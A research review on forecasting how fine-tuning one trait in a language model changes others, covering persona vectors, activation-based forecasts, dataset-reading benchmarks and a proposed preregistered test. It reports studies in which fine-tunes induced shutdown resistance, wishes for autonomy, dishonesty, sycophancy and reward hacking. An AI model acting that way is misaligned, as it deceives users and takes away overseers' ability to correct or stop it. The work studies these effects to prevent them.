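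Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two further models to test whether the gains came from overlap in subject matter. One received beneficial-trait data only about health, and improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including reward hacking in code. The other received no health or science conversations and still improved across ten evaluations of health and mental health. This is good evidence that the trained behaviour spreads to new subjects, but weaker evidence of coupling between different traits, because truthfulness in a conversation about medicine and truthfulness on a deception test are arguably the same trait in two settings. To measure coupling, they would have to train one trait at a time and score the other fourteen.

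They measured a kind of co-occurrence across finished models instead of personas. Over a range of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of only 0.11. The combined score for the beneficial traits correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.25 on average and 0.84 with a test of deception. Such weak average correlations gave little reason to expect improvement on 83% of the evaluations. Finished models differ in many ways at once, which can obscure what a single change in training would do. A useful follow-up would be to check whether the evaluations that correlated most with the trained traits also improved most.

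### Models that claim to be conscious

Training can also target what a model believes about itself. Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to claim they are conscious. Resolution, a research organisation that plans to study such links systematically, reports that this changed a broad cluster of the models' preferences, including those about being shut down and having autonomy. Rivera and Africa (2026) found a similar change in models fine-tuned to claim they are artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

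The persona account easily explains this link, since most characters who call themselves conscious would rather not be switched off. But a trait map built from human characters would probably miss it, because nearly all of them are conscious and the trait barely varies. A researcher would need a population of AI characters, some of whom claim to be conscious and some of whom deny it. The influence of science fiction on these characters may even help predict the side effect, if the fine-tuned models drew on the same stories.

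A suitable control would be to train the model to make a different claim about itself in the same format, such as a false statement about which company built it. If that also changed its stated wish for autonomy, the claim of consciousness would not be the cause.

### The sarcasm case

The same kind of character training can have opposite effects in two models. In *Context Awareness* (2026), Giuseppe Birardi and colleagues fine-tuned characters already trained from the constitutions for goodness, sarcasm and so on, using harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They asked each resulting model eight general questions, 50 times for each harmful dataset, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. They classed answers scoring 30 or less as critically misaligned.

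| Model | Mean alignment without character training | Mean alignment with sarcasm training | Critically misaligned answers with sarcasm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 65.9 | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.0 | 85.4 | 5.3% |

Qwen without character training gave critically misaligned answers 7.0% of the time. With 1,200 answers per model, the fall to 5.3% could be due to chance, but the rise in mean alignment is more convincing because all the other Qwen characters showed a similar rise. But the choice of character mattered a lot in Llama, where the good and loving characters gave no critically misaligned answers.

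These figures reflect an interaction between two rounds of training, which is harder to predict than a single link between traits. The first round makes the model sarcastic, and the second trains it on harmful data to show how sarcasm changes its response. A sarcastic model might also score badly before it sees any harmful data, so a clean comparison would subtract each character's score from before the second round.

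On Qwen, even the character trained to be misaligned came out better than the model with no character training. Commenters on the post suggested that any extra fine-tuning may make a model harder to change later, and asked for a neutral fine-tune as a control. Birardi agreed and described plans for one, with a constitution of statements such as "I respond to questions when asked". The commenters' explanation could account for why every trained character protected Qwen, but it cannot account for why sarcasm made Llama so much worse. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a comparable baseline when they fine-tuned their models on unsafe medical answers, and the model with beneficial traits lost less of its alignment, so the content of earlier training probably matters too.

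The Qwen result also appears to conflict with *Side Effects of Character Training*, in which sarcasm training made the same model more misaligned. The two tests measure different things. EigenBench compares answers to dilemmas against a constitution that describes covert malice, while GPT-4.1-mini scored answers to eight general questions on an absolute scale. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the misalignment-trained Qwen got nearly full marks for alignment on those questions (98.1), even though its constitution describes quiet pleasure in causing harm. This test will therefore miss much of what sarcasm training does.

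### Carrying a map from one model to another

The effect on the target trait does carry over between models. In all six that Baines and colleagues tested, from three families, scaling up an adapter moved its target trait fairly steadily. Side effects have been much less consistent, and the sarcasm case shows that they can change sign between models under training as well as under steering. A developer who relied on a map drawn from Llama would have reason to avoid sarcastic training data in Qwen, where it seems to have done little harm on the same test. Relying on a map drawn from Qwen, the developer would have missed the harm in Llama.

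The two models' worst answers may help explain the difference. According to Birardi, Llama's were repetitive and contemptuous, often opening with "Oh yes" or "Ah yes", while Qwen's were often not sarcastic at all and expressed a wish for power or rigid views about gender roles. "Sarcasm" covers both dry irony and open contempt, and the two models may have learned different mixtures. A researcher could test this by sampling sarcastic characters from both base models and scoring their contempt on separate texts. If Llama's characters were clearly more contemptuous, a map of each model's own base version might have predicted the difference. If the characters were similar, the cause would have to be post-training or the character training itself, and a base-model map could not detect it.

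Moving a map between versions of one model looks safer than moving it between model families. Baines and colleagues trained their adapters on post-trained Llama, then attached them to blends of its base and post-trained weights. The adapters still worked on a blend that was only a quarter post-trained. The measured effects weakened in blends closer to the base model, though this may be because base models answer multiple-choice questionnaires poorly. The test measured only each adapter's effect on its own trait, so it doesn't show whether the side effects also carry over between versions.

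## Forecasting a fine-tune before it is run

Developers can test a finished model only for the side effects that someone thought to test for. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a business-skills dataset that made the model less honest, and the problem came to light only after deployment. Researchers have tried several ways to predict such effects.

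| Forecast | What it requires | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Data projection | The dataset, the model's activations and a persona vector for each trait | How much each of those traits will change |
| Mean-activation injection | The dataset and the model's activations | Any behaviour that a researcher can test for |
| Reading the dataset | The dataset and a capable language model | Which behaviours on a list will appear |
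| Probit line | Earlier fine-tunes, and the trait's rate in the training domain | The same trait's rate in another domain |
| Trait map | Personas sampled from the base model, and the name of the trained trait | Changes in every other trait on the map |

### Data projection

Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, also used them to screen training data. Let a(x, y) be the model's average activation over the tokens of an answer y to a prompt x, and let v be the persona vector. For each training example, they compare the dataset's answer y with the answer y′ that the model gives to the same prompt before fine-tuning:

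projection difference = average over examples of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v / |v|

Subtracting the model's own answer removes the effect of the prompts. If a dataset's answers average 7 along the hostility vector and the model's own answers average 6, the prompts account for most of the 7, and training should add little hostility.

Anthropic's summary *Persona vectors* (2025) reports that this measure predicted well which datasets would make two small models more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to making things up. Training on a dataset containing wrong answers to maths problems raised all three traits. The researchers also scored samples from a large collection of real conversations and trained models on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and randomly chosen ones. The samples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophancy, even after a language model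 removed those that openly showed the trait.

The results can be hard to interpret. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of teaching a model the same false facts by projecting the training texts onto eight persona vectors. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two for every fact. The researchers do not consider this difference a clear sign of misalignment and would not expect it in texts written another way. They also point out that the method cannot detect a problem unless someone has chosen a vector for it.

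For an untrained trait, data projection is closely related to direction similarity. Suppose the training answers shift the activations by a distance d, exactly along the hostility direction. Their projection on the dishonesty vector is then

d × cos(hostility, dishonesty)

so the forecast for dishonesty is only as good as the cosine. Real datasets also shift activations in other directions, and projection can pick up those shifts. That is an advantage over a trait map, which would give the same forecast for every dataset labelled "hostile".

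### Mean-activation injection

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, dispense with trait vectors. They run the model on each training example, record the activation at the last token, and average over the dataset to get a vector h. They then add h to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

a′ = a + α × h

The method works like steering, except that the vector comes from the training data alone, with no contrasting examples. The test questions can be about anything, so the researcher doesn't need a vector for each behaviour.

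They tested the forecasting method on datasets that give a model a preference without mentioning it, an effect called subliminal learning. For example, a dataset might make a model fond of pandas even after people and language models had screened out anything about pandas. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
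| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right sign but missed most of the change, and the one for New York had the wrong sign. A control fine-tune partly explains the New York result. Training on ordinary data lowered the preference for New York to 0.8%, slightly below its level after training on the New York data. The injected vector may represent what is special about a dataset but not the general effects of fine-tuning.

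Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so these are not quite forecasts. The choice of α can reverse the prediction. With 32 Reagan examples, the injected model named Reagan 21.4% of the time at α = 2, which predicts a rise, and 3.2% at α = 3, which predicts a fall. The researchers also counted changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold differed between models and tasks. A fair test would choose α and the threshold on some datasets, then keep them fixed to forecast others.

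The method was less successful at ranking datasets by how unsafe they would make the model. It correctly predicted that two sets of ordinary instructions and two sets of code would all raise the rate of unsafe answers. But it predicted higher rates for the instruction sets (47.3% and 52.1%) than for the code sets (45.1% and 44.9%), and after training the code sets had higher rates (47.9% and 45.4%) than the instruction sets (41.9% and 44.9%).

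For Qwen3-14B, a forecast took about 450 seconds on one processor, and the fine-tune took 1,708 to 2,519 seconds. When training takes less than an hour, a developer may be better off running it and measuring the result. Forecasts are more useful when the fine-tune is large, when there are many candidate datasets, or when creating a misaligned model would itself be a risk.

### Reading the dataset

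A developer without access to activations can show the dataset to a language model and ask what training on it will do. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures such as deception and sycophancy. The forecaster must predict whether a fine-tune will increase a failure more than harmless fine-tuning does. The researchers measured the failures using models' answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match how the models behave in open conversation.

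The forecasts were scored with AUROC, the probability that a random case where the failure appeared got a higher forecast than a random case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models that forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.448.

A more elaborate system reached 0.801 on models and datasets it had not seen. One language model searches the dataset and writes a report on its harmful patterns, and another scores how strongly the data push towards each failure. A logistic regression then combines four numbers:

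- the score for the failure in question
- the highest score for any failure
- how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tunes
- how often the model shows the failure before training

About 22% of the test cases were positive, so a constant forecast of 22% would have had an average squared error of about 0.172 (0.22 × 0.78). The system's error was 0.134, a modest improvement.

The regression relied almost entirely on one of the two scores taken from the dataset, the highest score for any failure, which correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared. The system therefore seems to predict mainly how much will go wrong, and to use past frequencies to predict which failures are likely. A trait map is supposed to supply what is missing, a prediction of which traits a particular fine-tune will change.

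Ye and colleagues made the task harder by searching for datasets with side effects that readers would not expect. They collected 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 examples and aimed at one of eight behaviours. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. They then asked 21 machine-learning researchers and a version of GPT-5.6 to read 64 of the datasets and choose a behaviour from the list for each.

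| Counted as correct | Researchers | GPT-5.6 | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset induces | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Only the behaviour it was built to induce | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

Random guessing does so well in the top row because most of the datasets induce several behaviours. About 67% of them made the model resist being shut down, so a person who always gave that answer would have done slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 also gave that answer in most cases where it missed the intended behaviour. Knowing which traits change easily therefore helps a forecaster a good deal, even without reading the data.

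The results also give some hope for forecasting. Although the search used a single small model, 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five of the other models tested. Of the datasets whose side effect all three automated readers had missed, 53% did. Some effects did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training on the same data, and no method could predict those reliably.

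### Probit lines

Some of the most accurate forecasts concern how far a single trait spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same trait appeared in others, such as DIY. The two rates lie close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 16% into −1. With Φ⁻¹ as the symbol for this conversion, the line is

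Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Suppose earlier fine-tunes give a = −0.5 and b = 0.8. If a new model gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, its medical position is 1, so its predicted DIY position is −0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.3, a rate of about 62%. If training is weaker and the medical rate is 50%, the predicted DIY rate is about 31%.

For 14 combinations of trait, training domain and test domain, a single line through the results of all five models explained at least 90% of the variance (an R² of at least 0.9), even though the models had very different learning rates and other settings. A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. On this test, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was an outlier when trained on unsafe sports advice and tested on medicine, with a slope of 0.16 compared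 with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

The slope also depends on which layers the developer trains. For unsafe advice spreading from medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers, while changing the adapter size or regularisation strength shifted it by at most 0.13. The choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy, which appeared about as often in new domains as in the training domain.

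This complicates forecasts from personas, because a trait map contains no information about layers. Steering experiments don't provide it either. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering at the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

A probit line only predicts a single trait across domains, so it does not predict one trait from another. It also requires data from earlier fine-tunes and the new model's rate in the training domain, and the developer can only guess that rate before training. The approach could still help predict side effects if a similar line holds between traits. To test this, a researcher could plot dishonesty against hostility for models given different amounts of hostile training, and check whether the points from several models fall on one line. A trait map could then predict which pairs of traits have steep lines.

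### One trait from another

The most direct evidence on forecasting one trait from another comes from Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B on 24 traits, including agreeableness, risk-taking and power-seeking, using 50 example answers for each fine-tune. They then scored every resulting model on every trait and tested several ways of predicting the side effects.

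| Forecast | Rank correlation with measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tune on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Each trait's average movement under other fine-tunes | 0.58 |
| A system prompt that calls for the trained trait | 0.58 |
| A guess by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| A fine-tune on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The effect in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

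The average-movement forecast is the same whichever trait the developer is training. For example, it predicts that Qwen3.5-9B will care less about the user after any fine-tune, because most of the other fine-tunes had that effect. A trait map that scored 0.5 on this test could therefore have captured which traits go together, or only which traits tend to change whichever trait is trained.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the average movements were back towards the base model. Across the 24 traits, they correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and post-trained versions, and at 0.72 after correcting for the general tendency of extreme scores to move towards the middle. Fine-tuning on almost anything seems to undo part of the post-training. A developer could use this without running any fine-tunes, by measuring each trait's average level in the base model and expecting the post-trained model to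 drift towards it. This forecast uses the base model differently from a trait map, and the two forecasts could be added together.

Human correlations are the closest thing in the table to a trait map. Claude Opus 5.5 matched each trait to a similar one in personality psychology and gave the known correlation for each pair. The forecast did somewhat better, at about 0.41, on the pairs with the strongest human correlations. Training the models to be cooperative made them less agreeable, less caring towards users and more willing to carry out harmful requests. The forecast, based on human psychology, predicted the opposite, which was one of its worst errors.

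The low score for reverse effects suggests another limit, because a correlation gives the same forecast in both directions. If s is the correlation between the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A, and the effects in both directions vary equally, the best possible symmetric forecast has a correlation of

√((1 + s) / 2)

With s = 0.18, the correlation can be at most about 0.77, well above any forecast in the table, so the asymmetry does not rule out a useful trait map. Some of the asymmetry probably comes from the average movements, which can be large for one trait in a pair and small for the other. When Hunter and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, s was 0.56, which would allow a correlation of about 0.88.

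They also tested Warncke, Riché and Tan's hypothesis about in-context learning. They gave each model eight example answers that showed a trait, measured the other traits, and compared the changes with those from fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.67 in the base model and only 0.16 in its post-trained version. Reading examples and training on them therefore had similar side effects in the base model, which is encouraging. But the eight answers came from the same set as the training data, so the two methods could agree because of the answers' wording or style. The higher correlation is also for fine-tuning the base model, and developers usually fine-tune the post-trained one.

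Hunter and colleagues ran each fine-tune once and scored everything with one judge, although a second judge ranked a sample of the answers similarly. They think the persona selection model is right about the general direction of the changes but far from complete. In particular, it does not explain why supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same trait had different side effects.

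### What a map from a base model would add

No published study appears to have sampled personas from a base model, used them to build a fixed map of which traits go together, and tested the map's forecasts on new fine-tunes. Survey researchers have sampled personas from base models, and Hunter and colleagues have tested forecasts made with other predictors. Zeng and colleagues leave open the related question of whether a map made from persona vectors would still hold after fine-tuning.

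A persona map would use correlations between traits in the base model instead of those in humans. If cooperative characters in the base model also tend to go along with harmful requests, perhaps because many of them are obedient subordinates, the map would have correctly predicted the result that predictions from human psychology got wrong. If those characters tend to refuse, the map's prediction would have been wrong in the same way.

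The map also requires no earlier fine-tunes, and adding a trait to it takes little work. To add self-preservation, for example, a researcher can put the stored characters in a few new situations and score what they do. Repeating the fine-tunes on another model gave better forecasts in the table above, but only for traits that someone had scored in the resulting models, and every new dataset requires new training runs.

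A more ambitious version would use the training data itself. The researcher would place each life story before the training prompts, compute how likely that character is to give the dataset's answers, and apply the conditioning formula. Like data projection, this would distinguish between datasets that teach the same trait, but it would also use information about which traits occur together.

Hunter and colleagues published their data, so a first check could start immediately and would need no new training. A researcher could sample characters from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, score them on the 24 traits, map which traits go together, and compare that map with the measured side effects. The weakness is that those side effects are already public, so a researcher who tries five prompts and three ways of scoring will be tempted to report the combination that matches them best, much as with the injection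 strengths.

### A decisive test

A stronger test would commit to its forecasts before anyone runs the fine-tunes:

1. Choose two model families that have published both base and post-trained versions. Sample about 2,000 life stories from each base model, using several kinds of opening.
2. Score the characters on 24 traits, with separate texts for each trait, and compute the correlations. Fix the map, including the rules for excluding texts.
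3. Deposit the forecasts in a public registry with a time stamp. For each of the 552 ordered pairs of traits, they should give a rank, and for pairs with a clearly non-zero correlation also a sign.
4. Fine-tune the base and post-trained versions to raise and to lower each trait, using two independently written datasets and three random seeds. Add neutral fine-tunes made by the same procedure.
5. Measure every trait in every model, and score the forecasts with a method chosen in advance.

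This comes to 24 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 288 fine-tunes for each version of each model, plus controls. If 50 examples are enough for each fine-tune, as they were for most of the traits Hunter and colleagues studied, the training takes little compute. Measurement would take more, because with their 3,683 test questions, 288 models would produce about a million answers for a judge to score.

The judge that scores the fine-tuned models should come from a different model family than the judge that scored the characters. Otherwise, the same bias could affect both the map and the measurements and make a wrong forecast look correct.

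The measurements also need a known precision. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Training on data with known shares of harmful examples then shows how small a change the test can detect. A result of "no change" should come with an upper limit on the change the test could have missed. Otherwise, researchers could credit a map with correctly predicting no change when the test was too weak to find one.

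Reasoning can also hide side effects. Kaplan trained several copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, each with a different share of harmful answers. When the models reasoned before answering, their behaviour barely changed until the share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same models behaved steadily worse as the share grew. The test should therefore measure models that can reason with reasoning both on and off, and register a forecast for each setting.

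### Scoring the forecasts

The scoring should separate the effect of training a particular trait from the average change across fine-tunes. Suppose fine-tunes lower conscientiousness by about 20 points on average, but training for hostility lowers it by 30 and training for humour lowers it by 10. Subtracting this average leaves −10 for hostility and +10 for humour, and a trait map should predict these remaining effects. A forecast based only on which traits move easily would score about zero on this measure.

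Four baselines would show whether sampling personas was worth the trouble:

- a language model's guess, based on the trait descriptions and a sample of the training data
- the cosine between the two persona vectors
- the correlation between similar traits in people
- the change in the other trait when a system prompt calls for the trained one

Prompting will probably be the hardest baseline to beat. It did as well as average movement in the study by Hunter and colleagues, and it requires no sampling. But it did not predict the link between sarcasm and misalignment in *Side Effects of Character Training*, so one useful test would compare the methods only on trait pairs where safety training makes the prompted model refuse or overact.

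Repeating each fine-tune with different seeds shows how well any forecast could do. If the side effects from two seeds correlate at 0.6, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.6 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.82, and a perfect forecast would correlate with that average at about √0.82 ≈ 0.90. A map whose forecasts correlated with it at 0.45 would have reached half the possible correlation. The 552 pairs are not independent, because each trait appears in 46 of them, so a researcher should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole traits. This will give much wider intervals than treating every pair as a separate observation.

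### Results that would count against the map

If the map's correlation with the remaining effects were close to zero, knowing which traits occur together in characters would not help a developer predict how training one trait affects the others. The base-model fine-tunes would help to explain the failure. If the map predicted the effects in the base model but not in the post-trained one, that would mean post-training had changed the structure too much. If it failed in both, that would point to a problem with how the characters were measured or with the idea that fine-tuning acts like conditioning. In that case, if the few-shot prompts still predicted the side effects in the base model, the sampled characters would probably be at fault.

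Even a map that predicts side effects would be useless in practice if asking a language model for its guess worked equally well, because nobody would have a reason to sample thousands of characters. The most informative pairs are those on which the map and the guess disagree about the sign. The researcher should list these pairs in advance. If the guess is right about more of them, that should count heavily against the map, even if the overall correlations are similar.

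Forecasts that are right only for near-synonyms would also be a bad result. Power-seeking and self-preservation overlap in meaning, so a researcher could predict that they will rise together without a map of traits. To check for this, the researcher can separately score the pairs whose descriptions overlap least. The researcher should also separately score the pairs with the strongest correlations, because a developer would act on those forecasts. Predicting the wrong sign for these pairs would matter more than dozens of errors among correlations near zero.

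Using each family's map to predict side effects in the other family would test whether the personas have to come from the model being fine-tuned. If a map predicted equally well in both families, it would contain associations common to most training text, and developers could share a single map. That would undermine the case for sampling from each base model, though not for trait maps in general. The sarcasm results give some reason to expect differences between families, and a map that missed all of them would be little help in choosing data for a particular model.

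Finally, the two datasets for each trait might have very different side effects. If the side effects of two ways of teaching extraversion differed as much as those of teaching extraversion and teaching humour, no table of trait names could forecast them well, however accurately it was measured. The version that computes how likely each character is to write the actual training answers might still work, so the researcher should register its forecasts separately.
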